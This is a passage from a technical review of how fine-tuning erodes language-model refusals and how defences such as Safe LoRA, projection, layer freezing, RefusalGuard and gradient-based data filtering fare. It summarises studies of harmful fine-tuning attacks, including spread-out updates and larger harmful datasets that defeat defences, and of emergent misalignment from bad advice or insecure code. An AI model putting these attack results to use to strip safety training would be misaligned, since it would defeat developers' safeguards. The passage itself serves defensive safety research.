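Testing only general prompts can hide how much fine-tuning has weakened refusals. Chhabra and colleagues studied medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2. Under normal conditions, all three complied with none of 100 general harmful prompts, but with 28.8%, 17.0% and 8.5%, respectively, of harmful prompts in their own fields. SPECTRA lowered these rates to 11.6%, 6.5% and 7.1%.

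RESTA's effect also depended on the language of the question. For the LoRA models fine-tuned on Chinese and English instructions, it lowered the rate of unsafe answers to CatQA's English questions from 34.6% to 14.3%, a drop of about 1.2 in log-odds. On Chinese translations of the same questions, the rate fell from 55.1% to 37.8%, a drop of 0.7. The harmful examples used to build the safety vector came from the English version.

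An interaction term of zero may not be desirable. For example, fine-tuning on chemistry could enable a model to answer harmful questions that it previously couldn't. A safety vector made from the original model may have little effect on those answers, because the original couldn't give them. To make the model safe on those questions, the vector would need a larger effect in the fine-tuned model than in the original, so the interaction term would not be zero.

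Additive refusal margins are a more realistic requirement than disentanglement, but the safety vector must also affect harmful prompts differently from harmless ones in the same domain. If it raises every margin by 3, a harmful question and a harmless question that both start at −2 move to +1, and the model refuses both. Chhabra and colleagues found this kind of failure in an earlier method that adds a refusal direction to the model's activations on every prompt. Across five fine-tuned models, the method raised refusals of harmless instructions by an average of 94 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for SPECTRA.

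## Projection experiments: splitting one update into safety and other parts

RESTA repairs a fine-tuned model by adding a second update. Projection defences instead divide the update the model already has into a part that affects safety and a part that doesn't. For each weight matrix, they choose a set of directions at right angles to one another and collect them as the unit-length columns of a matrix U. The matrix P = UUᵀ projects onto those directions, and

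ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW.

This split of the weights is always exact, but the model's behaviour may not split the same way, because a single direction can affect both safety and the task. Suppose an update moves the weights one unit along each of two directions. The first raises a task score by 3 and lowers the refusal margin by 2, while the second raises the score by 1 and lowers the margin by 1. Removing the first direction cuts the loss of margin from 3 to 1, but it also cuts the task gain from 4 to 1, even though the model responds linearly. The parts of an update can also interact, so that, as in the earlier example of the product uv, parts that are harmless alone may be harmful together.

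### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, take their directions from the alignment update V, the weights of a chat model minus those of its base model. For each weight matrix they compute

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. If the cosine similarity between a LoRA update ΔW and CΔW is below a threshold, they replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise they leave it alone. The method needs no data and no further training.

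The hypothesis is that updates cause damage by departing from the alignment directions. But reversing an update's sign doesn't change whether it lies within those directions. The update −V turns the chat model back into its base model, which completely undoes the safety training. Yet −V lies entirely within the alignment directions, so an exact projection onto them would leave this update unchanged.

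C also rescales the update, so it is not an exact projection either. If V is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, C multiplies the first row of an update by 2.85 and the second by 0.32. If V is ten times smaller, the factors are 0.285 and 0.032. Hsu and colleagues also give an exact formula, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but for a square V of full rank this is the identity matrix, which leaves the update unchanged. The exact formula did restore safety in their test, so either V lacked full rank or the computed inverse was inaccurate.

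GPT-4 scored harmfulness from 1 to 5. The usefulness score is a chat benchmark score from 1 to 10 or, for summaries, the word overlap with reference summaries.

| Chat model and fine-tuning data | Harmfulness: original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | Usefulness: original | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 100 harmful examples | 1.06 | 4.66 | 1.06 | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama-3-8B, 100 harmful examples | 1.10 | 4.64 | 1.10 | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 |
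| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 1.06 | 2.25 | 1.09 | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 1.06 | 2.63 | 1.30 | 34% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 1.10 | 1.65 | 1.27 | 28.7% | 49.4% | 49.0% |

When the training data was purely harmful, Hsu and colleagues projected every LoRA update, and both models ended up close to their original scores on both measures. Deleting the updates would have done the same, so these runs don't show that the method separates the safety part of an update from the rest. The summarization runs are better evidence because the models kept almost all of their new skill. For Llama-2, this took projecting only about 11% of the updates, and projecting more tended to make the summaries worse.

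In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that Safe LoRA did much worse. They safety-trained Llama-3-8B themselves, using LoRA and 2,000 preference examples, then fine-tuned it on school maths with 5% harmful data. Safe LoRA lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 53.2% to 45.0%, while maths accuracy fell from 51.0% to 27.2%. Their own method reached 15.4% unsafe answers and 55.6% accuracy. It replaces selected weights with those of a reference model extrapolated past the safety-trained one, so it adds safety training as well as removing damage.

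The source of the alignment directions may matter less than this contrast suggests. *SafeMERGE* (2025) built them for Qwen-2 once from the base model and once from a model tuned on 500 safety examples, and most of the projected updates were the same.

### How much of the repair is shrinkage

C can shrink an update as well as change its direction, so a fair test has to compare it with shrinking alone. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, using Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on 100 harmful examples. They divided VVᵀ by the square of V's largest singular value, so their version cannot enlarge an update. The table shows refusal rates on harmful prompts when they projected every update.

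| Repair | Share of the update's length left | Attack on all weight matrices | Attack on attention only | Spread-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Projection | 8–17% | 88–96% | 80–94% | 94–98% |
| Shrinking to the same length | 8–17% | 48–78% | 28–70% | 94–98% |
| Random subspace | 42–46% | 2–36% | 2–22% | 44–78% |

Shrinking an update without changing its direction restored many of the refusals. Projection restored more after the two ordinary attacks, so the alignment directions helped there. They made no difference against an attacker who had trained the update to spread its length evenly over many directions. The random subspaces left far more of the update in place, so their poor results are weak evidence of which directions matter.

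### The same directions carry useful and harmful learning

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea behind these defences without the rescaling. They used base and chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. For each weight matrix, they used a singular value decomposition to rank the directions of the alignment update by size, then projected later updates onto the largest ones.

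Each chat model was fine-tuned on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. One control chose directions from the alignment update at random instead of by rank, and another took them from a random matrix. The share of an update's squared length inside the subspace spanned by the chosen directions grew in proportion to the number of directions. This share was the same for top-ranked directions as for random ones, and the same for maths updates as for harmful ones. Neither kind of update is therefore concentrated in the alignment directions.

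The effects on behaviour did differ. The next table gives results for models that received only the part of the update lying in half of the directions, either the top half or a half taken from a random matrix. Maths accuracy was measured on models given the maths update, and harmfulness, on a scale of 1 to 5, on models given the harmful update.

| Model | Accuracy: chat model | Random half | Top half | Full update | Harmfulness: chat model | Random half | Top half | Full update |
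|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13% | 22% | 25% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.34 | 3.51 | 4.07 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 25% | 26% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.61 | 3.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 47% | 53% | 55% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.74 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 61% | 64% | 65% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 74% | 75% | 76% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.66 | 2.12 |

In every model, the top half carried more of both the maths gain and the harm than the random half. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these top directions, and that they amplify useful and harmful learning equally. The first conclusion fits the table better than the second. Averaged over the five models, the top half kept 47% of the accuracy gain and 54% of the harmfulness, compared with 35% and 30% for the random half. The top half's lead was therefore about twice as large for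 harm (24 points) as for maths (12 points). These shares are rough, because some of the accuracy gains are only a few points. Still, they are evidence against Safe LoRA's approach of keeping the part of the update inside the alignment directions.

The random halves also give a rough test of additivity. If effects add, a random half of an update should have half the full effect on average. The random halves averaged 53% of the accuracy gain and 45% of the rise in harmfulness seen with random projections that kept 99% of the directions, although single results ranged from 32% to 67%. Linear reasoning therefore roughly predicted the average effect of keeping half of an update, even though the attempt to sort the update into safe and harmful parts failed. "Not linearly distinct" in the title means that no linear subspace isolates safety, not that the models respond nonlinearly.

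Ponkshe and colleagues then removed the top directions from an update trained on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful data. Training on this mixture had raised Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99. As they removed more directions, accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, but it didn't reduce harmfulness any faster.

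Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-1.5B did not give a cleaner split, and neither did using DPO for the safety training of Llama-3.2-1B. General knowledge and refusals of harmless prompts barely changed in the two models where they were measured, so neither a loss of ability nor blanket refusal explains the results.

A version that took its directions from safety training alone is less convincing, because the trained model had little safety to locate. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B still scored 3.54 for harmfulness, against 4.27 for its base model, and harmful fine-tuning raised that score only to 3.84.

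### Overlap between updates

The top alignment directions might simply be the wrong place to look. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main directions of whole updates. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ of them, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

which is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. If a distinct safety subspace existed, they argue, the alignment update and the harmful update should share it, because they change safety in opposite ways. All pairs overlapped more than chance, but the strongest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates. In the models with only safety training, it was between the maths and safety updates.

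This comparison could easily miss a small safety subspace. Suppose two updates each have 500 main directions and share only one, which refusals depend on. Their overlap is 1/500, or 0.002, which would be undetectable against the overlap from directions that all fine-tuning shares. Ranking directions by the size of the weight change has a similar weakness, since a small change can have a large effect on refusals. The Fisher matrix discussed earlier instead ranks directions by their effect on the model's output.

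The overlap may also depend on how a model learned to refuse. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compared the main directions of safety updates with those of the model's weight matrices. The similarity was typically below 0.1 with LoRA but generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning. This gives some reason to expect a cleaner split after LoRA safety training, although the paper compared safety updates with the model's weights, not with updates from other tasks.

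### Constraints during training

A defence that acts after training has to divide an update whose parts developed together. One alternative is to constrain training itself. *SafeGrad* (2025) does this at each step. If g is the gradient of the task loss and a that of a loss on safe behaviour, a step of −ηg changes the safety loss by about −ηa·g. When a·g is negative, the step would make the model less safe, so *SafeGrad* replaces g with

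g − (a·g/‖a‖²)a,

which makes the first-order change zero. Second-order changes remain and can build up over many steps. Still, a fresh a at each step follows the safety gradient as it turns. A subspace fixed at the start can't do this, which matters because Springer and colleagues argue that updates which begin at right angles to the sensitive directions don't stay that way.

*RefusalGuard* constrains the model's internal activations instead of its weights. It first finds a small set of directions in the activations that control refusals in the original model. It then freezes all the weights and trains small modules that edit the activations, adding the penalty

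λ‖P(h̃ − h)‖²,

where h and h̃ are the activations before and after the edit and P projects onto the refusal directions. The modules can change everything else freely.

After training on ten harmful examples, attack success on AdvBench was 70.5% with LoRA and 0.9% with *RefusalGuard* for Llama-3.1-8B, and 69.0% and 1.3% for Gemma-2-9B. Two other methods that act on activations gave rates between 12% and 26%. But *RefusalGuard* had the lowest scores on ordinary tasks. On school maths, Llama scored 67.0% with *RefusalGuard* and 76.0% with LoRA, while Gemma scored 60.4% and 70.5%.

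*RefusalGuard* reports that Llama refused 99% of the AdvBench prompts, but it also reports a figure of 21%, which is presumably the share of answers with the highest harmfulness rating. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same answers. The main comparison also lacks a control that penalises the same number of random directions. Without it, the low attack success could come partly from a general limit on how much the modules can change, which would also fit the lower task scores.

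### Frozen layers and relocated damage

Other defences protect whole layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies consecutive middle layers that are crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from ordinary ones. It reports that freezing these layers during fine-tuning preserves much of the model's safety without hurting its performance.

Lee and colleagues tested this kind of defence on six chat models from four families. To find the layers that mattered, they first removed a model's refusals with LoRA training on 100 harmful examples. They then ran the trained model and the original on the same text, replacing the trained model's activations at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations at layer 12 had almost no effect, but replacing them at layer 15 restored most refusals. The later layers could therefore still produce refusals when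 they received the original's activations.

Freezing every layer up to that depth did not stop the attack. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama's 32 and repeated the attack on the rest, and refusals still fell from 92–96% to at most 1%. In the other five models, each frozen up to its own measured depth, refusals fell to at most 4%. In Llama, replacing activations now restored refusals only from layer 27 or 28. Some of this shift is automatic, because the frozen layers compute the same activations in both models and swapping them changes nothing. But that only explains a shift to just above the frozen layers, and the damage appeared about ten layers above them in Llama and two to nine layers above them in the other models.

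Even if the layers that recognise a harmful request are protected, training can still disrupt refusal in the later layers, which the refusal must pass through to reach the output. Changing early layers can also disrupt refusal. Training only the first four layers cut refusals to between 0% and 32% in all six models.

Freezing did help when there was little harmful data. With five harmful examples, Llama with frozen lower layers still refused 91–96% of harmful prompts. It refused only 16–24% when the same number of top layers were frozen instead, so the location mattered. Freezing the lower layers still worked with ten harmful examples, but the protection had collapsed by 25. In a mixture of 100 examples, the model with frozen lower layers refused 74–92% of harmful prompts when 5% of the examples were harmful, but only 8–14% when 15% were. It learned its ordinary task in both cases. Freezing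 can therefore protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker can get around it by using more.

How badly freezing failed at 100 examples depends on the measure. In OLMo-2-13B, the refusal rate after the attack was at most 2% without frozen layers and at most 1% with them. But freezing lowered the share of answers that a safety classifier called unsafe from 89–95% to 23–63%. Many of the answers not called unsafe repeated the request and added that it was illegal or unethical. These answers don't match a list of refusal phrases, but they give the attacker nothing useful.

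### Splitting an update by its own directions

Lee and colleagues also tried removing the two largest singular directions of the harmful update itself, which does not require the alignment update. After short attacks on the attention layers, this restored refusals to 76–100% in four models, while removing two random directions never restored them to more than 26%. Removing the random directions took away less of the update's length, so the comparison again confounds direction with the amount removed.

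The repair worked less well the longer the attacker trained. When the attacker trained all of Llama's weight matrices, removing the top two directions restored refusals to 85% if the attacker had made one pass over the data, but to only 34% after eight passes. The repair failed completely against the spread-out attack, because that update's length was distributed over all 16 available directions and there was no dominant pair to remove.

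When an update is trained on a mixture of harmless and harmful data, a split also has to preserve the useful part. Lee and colleagues found the smallest number of directions whose removal repaired refusals in nine such updates. How much of the useful part survived depended on the measure. On average, the repaired models kept 98% of the improvement in the likelihood of reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in word overlap between their own answers and the references.

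### Where the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible. Ponkshe and colleagues show that the main alignment directions don't separate harmful from useful learning in a finished update. *RefusalGuard* finds its directions by their effect on refusals and protects them during training, so it doesn't need a weight subspace devoted only to safety. Its task scores are lower, as one would expect if those directions also served other purposes. Freezing layers worked in some experiments and failed in others, but these results are also compatible given the different amounts of harmful data.

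The evidence on Safe LoRA conflicts. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the part of a harmful update inside the top alignment directions was more harmful than a random part of equal squared length. Lee and colleagues found that a projection favouring those directions left an update less harmful than the original update shrunk to the same length. Their methods also differed. Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights on 4,000 harmful examples, cut off the lower-ranked directions sharply and had a model rate harmfulness. Lee and colleagues used LoRA on 100 examples, weighted the directions gradually and counted refusals.

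LoRA could explain much of the difference. In Lee and colleagues' ordinary attacks, two directions held about half or more of an update's squared length, and removing them often restored refusals. A projection that happened to suppress those two would remove most of the harm, even if the alignment directions had no special connection with safety. Full fine-tuning may spread the harm over many more directions, as the spread-out attack was designed to do, in which case removing a few would not be enough.

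## Attribution studies: forecasting safety damage from gradients

Gradient attribution is meant to forecast which training examples will damage safety, whereas projection needs a finished update, or at least a training run to constrain. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used gradient attribution to find the harmless examples that weaken refusals most.

By the first-order prediction, one gradient step with learning rate η on an example z lowers the loss on another example z′ by about

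η∇ℓ(z)·∇ℓ(z′).

The inner product contains the neural tangent kernel. If z′ is a harmful request paired with a compliant answer, a large positive value means that training on z makes the compliant answer more likely. Computing the inner product takes one gradient per example and no training.

### A forecast of the refusal margin

He and colleagues took ten harmful requests and averaged the gradients for their compliant answers (g_harm) and for refusals of the same requests (g_safe). They then scored each harmless example by

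g(z)·(g_harm − g_safe).

Each loss is a negative log-probability, so g_harm − g_safe is the gradient of the average refusal margin. The score therefore predicts how far one step on z lowers that margin, except that it uses rescaled gradients and only the first ten tokens of each answer.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-scoring examples and on the 100 lowest-scoring ones. Attack success, the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating, was 0% before fine-tuning.

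| Data and score | Top 100 | Random 100 | Bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, g_harm only | 46.6% | 13.0% | 53.1% |
| Alpaca, g_harm − g_safe | 66.5% | 13.0% | 3.8% |
| Dolly, g_harm only | 4.9% | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| Dolly, g_harm − g_safe | 53.3% | 8.2% | 17.5% |

With g_harm alone, the examples ranked safest did more damage than those ranked most harmful. He et al. suspect confounding factors. A simpler reason may be that g_harm forecasts only the compliant answer's log-probability, not its margin over the refusal. The compliant answer can become less likely while the refusal's log-probability falls even faster, in which case the model complies more often.

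Their similarity figures fit this explanation. The gradients of random Alpaca examples pointed slightly away from those of the harmful examples, with a cosine similarity of about −0.04, yet training on them still raised attack success from 0% to 13%. Similarity to harmful data also did not predict the amount of damage. Examples whose answers were lists had a similarity of 0.05 and school maths examples had 0.01, but training on 100 random examples of either kind raised attack success to about 40%.

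### The length of the gradient

An inner product depends on the sizes of both gradients and the angle between them. He and colleagues removed the effect of size because the raw products favoured short answers. However, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that a score based on gradient size, which needs no harmful reference data, identified harmless data that did about as much damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) likewise links large gradients to the loss of safety, and its method skips those examples during training.

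This makes sense because answers to which the model assigns low probability tend to have longer gradients and need larger updates. But gradient length can't be used to tell harmful training from protective training, since an example that teaches a model to refuse a request it now answers would also have a long gradient.

### What influence functions add

The inner product describes one step from the current weights. An influence function estimates where training would have ended if one example had counted slightly more. For a behaviour φ, such as the average log-probability of harmful answers, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula

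influence of z on φ = −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

where H is the Hessian of the training loss and all derivatives are at the trained weights. Replacing H with the identity matrix gives the plain inner product, up to sign convention.

H⁻¹ accounts for the effect of the other training examples. One example moves the weights much less in directions where the training loss curves sharply than in directions where it is nearly flat, because moving them there would raise the loss on the rest of the data more. Suppose the curvature is 100 along one weight and 1 along another, with ∇ℓ(z) = (1, 1) and ∇φ = (1, −0.5). The plain inner product gives −(1 − 0.5) = −0.5, so the example seems to reduce the behaviour. With H⁻¹ included, the influence is −(0.01 − 0.5) = +0.49, so the example increases it.

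The correction accounts for the curvature of the training loss but not of φ. Influence functions still assume that φ responds linearly to the change in weights, and summing the influences of several examples assumes that their effects are additive.

### Removing and keeping bad advice

The best test of an attribution score is to retrain without the examples it picks out. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They trained LoRA adapters on OLMo 3 7B with 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked the model 44 unrelated or loosely related questions and had another language model judge the answers. The starting model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time, while the fine-tuned model gave misaligned ones about 45% of the time.

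Paulo and colleagues sampled answers from the misaligned model and computed a gradient contrasting its worse answers with its better ones. They ranked the training examples against this gradient and retrained the model 12 times on each filtered dataset. Removing the most influential 20% of examples lowered misalignment to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% barely changed it.

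An influence function with an approximate Hessian did only slightly better than the cosine similarity between gradients. Both did better than WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is. Removing the advice that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect. A separate test used an equal mix of good and bad advice. WildGuard distinguished the two almost perfectly, but filtering by influence still reduced misalignment slightly more, so the influence score measures something other than how harmful an example looks.

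The ranking was also predictive between the extremes. Paulo and colleagues split the ranked examples into ten equal groups and trained a model on each group alone. Misalignment generally rose with predicted influence, though not at every step. The top group produced about 20 percentage points more misalignment than a random tenth of the data, and the bottom group about 20 points less.

But the examples' contributions were not additive. Training on a random 5% of them misaligned the model slightly more than training on the full dataset. If every example contributed equally and independently, 5% of the data would cause 5% of the rise in misalignment, or about 2 points instead of the 40 or more observed.

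Training on only the most influential 5% of the data produced up to 60% misalignment, more than training on the whole dataset. If contributions were additive, the other 95% would have to reduce misalignment. But training on only the least influential 5% raised it to about 20%, so negative contributions can't reconcile these results with additivity.

### Why the ranking survives when the sum fails

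All of this could happen even if the network responded linearly to its weights, because training on similar examples is repetitive and the gradient shrinks as the model learns what they have in common. Suppose the network is linear and each training step closes 20% of the remaining gap to some final value. One pass over 5% of the advice data takes about 18 steps, which close 98% of the gap. The full dataset takes about 369 steps. Multiplying the effect of the first step by 369 would overestimate the total change by a factor of more than 70.

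The final value then depends on something closer to an average of the data than a sum. For example, suppose a model has one weight and 100 training examples, half with target 0.6 and half with 0.3. With squared loss, the weight settles at the average target, 0.45. The influence function predicts that removing an example with target y moves the weight by (0.45 − y)/100.

| Examples kept | Predicted final weight | Actual final weight |
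|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| All but 20 of the high-target examples | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| All but 20 of the low-target examples | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| A random 5 (average) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Only 10 high-target examples | 0.465 | 0.60 |

The predicted ranking is right throughout. The predicted size of the shift is good for removing a fifth of the data, but for training on a selected tenth, the true shift is ten times the prediction.

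The example also explains why random removal has so little effect. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, so their influences do too. Influence functions measure each example relative to the rest of the dataset, so they can't give the dataset's total effect on safety. An example with negative influence can still be harmful to train on by itself, as the least influential bad advice was.

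This account is incomplete because it doesn't explain why misalignment fell slightly as Paulo and colleagues added more data. Their models also trained for only one pass, so they had probably not reached a minimum.

Kowal and colleagues found the same pattern in other data. In mixtures that were half benign and half misaligned, fine-tuning on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model much more "evil", as rated by a judge, than fine-tuning on the full mixture. For insecure code, the rating was about 1 out of 100 with the full mixture and roughly ten times higher with only the top examples.

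Useful learning can also level off before all the data is used. On a dataset of ordinary conversations, training on 5% of the examples, chosen for safety, gave the same chat benchmark score as training on the full dataset (67, up from 38) and a lower evil rating (0.8 instead of 2.3). The best filter in that test measured the model's internal activations on each example along a direction associated with the evil trait. It used no gradients and ran about 20 times as fast as an influence function. *DataShield* (2026) also ranks harmless examples by their activations, using a direction associated with compliance. Activation scores were less reliable when the training data looked unlike the harmful behaviour. On maths solutions with deliberate mistakes, for instance, the fast filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples.

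### Filtering almost a million examples

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, applied gradient attribution to Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, computes gradients only in the last four blocks of a model and compresses them heavily. Processing the whole dataset with the small Qwen3-0.6B took about an hour on eight GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of known unsafe answers and fine-tuned four models on the rest. The table shows attack success when an automated search looks for a jailbreak suffix for each harmful request. The "margin score" is their implementation of the g_harm − g_safe method.

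| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Margin score | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo-2-1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues report that attack success fell by up to 22% in the three smaller models. That is the relative drop in Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%, or about 11 percentage points. Under a second attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several conversation turns, attack success fell by 3 to 7 points. Scores on ordinary tasks mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

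The margin score's worse performance doesn't show that leaving out g_safe helps, because SimpleLoRIF also compares each example with clusters of unsafe answers instead of one average. The result is still odd, since subtracting g_safe was essential in the original experiments.

Leaving it out may even have done harm, because SimpleLoRIF removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets of safety data, including refusals of harmful requests. A refusal and a compliant answer to similar requests can have similar gradients, because the two texts share a topic. This might explain why attack success rose again when Reddy and colleagues removed more of Llama-3.2-1B's training data. It fell from 38.0% to 35.0%, 33.7% and 30.3% as they removed 5%, 10% and 20%, but rose to 39.0% when they removed 40%. They suggest that the 40% cut took out data that supports safety. Someone who extrapolated from the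 first three cuts would have forecast a further improvement.

They left out the curvature correction because they needed only a ranking, but H⁻¹ can change the order of the examples and even the sign of an effect, as in the two-weight example above. A better reason is that the Hessian helped only a little in the bad-advice experiments.

### Scores before and after the damage

A forecast of safety damage has to work before fine-tuning. Reddy and colleagues tested one on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which causes emergent misalignment when a model is fine-tuned on it, and 6,000 matched examples of secure code. They scored each example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of harmful answers from a misaligned model. The AUC for this score is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, so 0.5 is chance.

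| Model computing the gradients | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

In the misaligned Mistral model, the gradients clearly link insecure code to the harmful answers, but in the original model the AUC is slightly worse than guessing. Attribution could therefore help to explain the damage afterwards but would not have predicted it. The high AUC in the misaligned model also needs a control that uses that model's harmless answers as targets, because learning to write insecure code could by itself make the gradients of the two kinds of code differ.

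The bad-advice rankings also come from a model that was already misaligned, so they are explanations after the fact. The margin score and the filtering of Tulu 3 are forecasts, because their gradients come from models that had not trained on the data in question.

### Scores from another model

Ranking training data with a small model's gradients and using the ranking for a large model would save a lot of compute. This worked for Tulu 3, where a ranking from a model with 0.6 billion weights improved the data for one with 8 billion. He et al. found partial transfer between models. The 100 Alpaca examples they selected with Llama-2-7B raised attack success on that model by 54 points more than random examples did. The difference was 33 points on Llama-2-13B, 17 on Llama-3-8B and 15 on Gemma-7B.

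Rankings of bad advice transferred less well. Between runs of the same model with different random seeds, the rank correlation was 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, it was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. When Paulo and colleagues filtered one model's data with another model's scores, the effect was usually in the right direction but smaller than with the model's own scores. Transfer wasn't reliably better between models from the same family.

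Transfer failed most clearly for insecure code. When Reddy and colleagues had the misaligned Qwen model score code against Mistral's harmful answers instead of its own, the AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247, so secure code usually scored as more harmful than insecure code. When Mistral scored code against Qwen's answers, the AUC fell only from 0.865 to 0.832.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and broad misalignment is less direct than the link between training data and general safety damage, and so more specific to each model. The variety of the data may matter too. Tulu 3 mixes maths, code, chat and safety examples, and many models' gradients could reflect such large differences. The bad-advice examples are all alike in form, which leaves only subtle differences to rank.

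### Forecasting from what the model refuses

*Safety Offset Learning* tests a forecast that needs no gradients. Fine-tuning an over-refusing model on ordinary answers to the harmless requests it declines trains it to comply, and the paper tests how far that change carries over to harmful requests.

In the main comparison, four datasets paired the same 100 harmless answers with requests whose wording made Llama-3.1-8B increasingly likely to refuse before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the mean harmfulness of its answers to harmful requests rose in the same order, at 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 on a scale of 1 to 5. With the original wording it was 1.00. Each result comes from a single run.

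The forecast failed across nine other datasets, in which surface features of the requests triggered the refusals. The rank correlation between the initial refusal rate and later attack success was only 0.10 across these datasets. The model initially refused 94% of the requests in one dataset and 91% in another, but attack success after fine-tuning was 5% for the first and 69% for the second. *Safety Offset Learning* attributes the difference to shortcuts. If a simple cue triggers the refusals, the model can learn to ignore that cue without changing its other refusals.

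The first-order formula helps explain both results. The initial refusal rate indicates how badly the model fits the training answer, but not how much the correction carries over to harmful prompts. This carry-over may have been similar across the four matched datasets, which would explain why the refusal rate was enough to rank them. A gradient inner product includes both factors, but nobody has checked whether it would have separated the two datasets with refusal rates above 90%.

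In a separate run, the update from frequently refused requests had a cosine similarity of 0.14 with an update from harmful data, compared with 0.11 for the same answers paired with the original requests. This difference is small given how differently the two datasets affected safety, so comparing whole updates would probably not have been enough to predict the damage.

### From a ranking to the size of the effect

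None of these studies compares a predicted change in refusals or misalignment with the measured change. Many of the scores couldn't be used for this comparison because they rely on cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the gradients and so can't predict the size of the change.

The final training loss is a better guide to the size of the damage, though it is known only after training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. On 320 questions about harm, the correlation between the final training loss and the model's alignment score was 0.84, so runs that learned the bad advice more thoroughly tended to be more misaligned. No schedule gave a noticeably safer model at the same or lower loss.

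Zhang and colleagues also predicted which questions a misaligned model would answer badly. The original model's activations on each question explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores after fine-tuning. Fitting this predictor requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it can estimate scores for untested questions only after the training run.

The amount of data cannot replace a measure of size. *Safety Offset Learning* varied the share of frequently refused requests in a dataset of 1,000 harmless examples. The second row below gives a proportional forecast, interpolated linearly between the two end results.

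| Share of frequently refused requests | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, measured | 4% | 11% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 72% | 94% |
| Attack success, proportional forecast | 4% | 13% | 31% | 49% | 67% | 85% | 94% |

Here most of the damage comes from the last 30% of the data, whereas the first 5% of the bad advice was enough for the full effect, so no single correction for the amount of data could fit both cases. Measuring damage by counting refusals explains only part of the late rise, because the log-odds of attack success also grow three times as much between 70% and 100% of the data as between 10% and 70%.

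Retraining on many random subsets of the training examples could directly measure how much of the change in the refusal margin is a sum of separate contributions and how much comes from interactions between examples. Kowal and colleagues describe an existing approach of this kind, datamodelling, which fits a predictor to the results of such runs. Using it here would require many fine-tuning runs, which gradient attribution is meant to avoid.

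## Emergent misalignment: several linear predictions tested on one phenomenon

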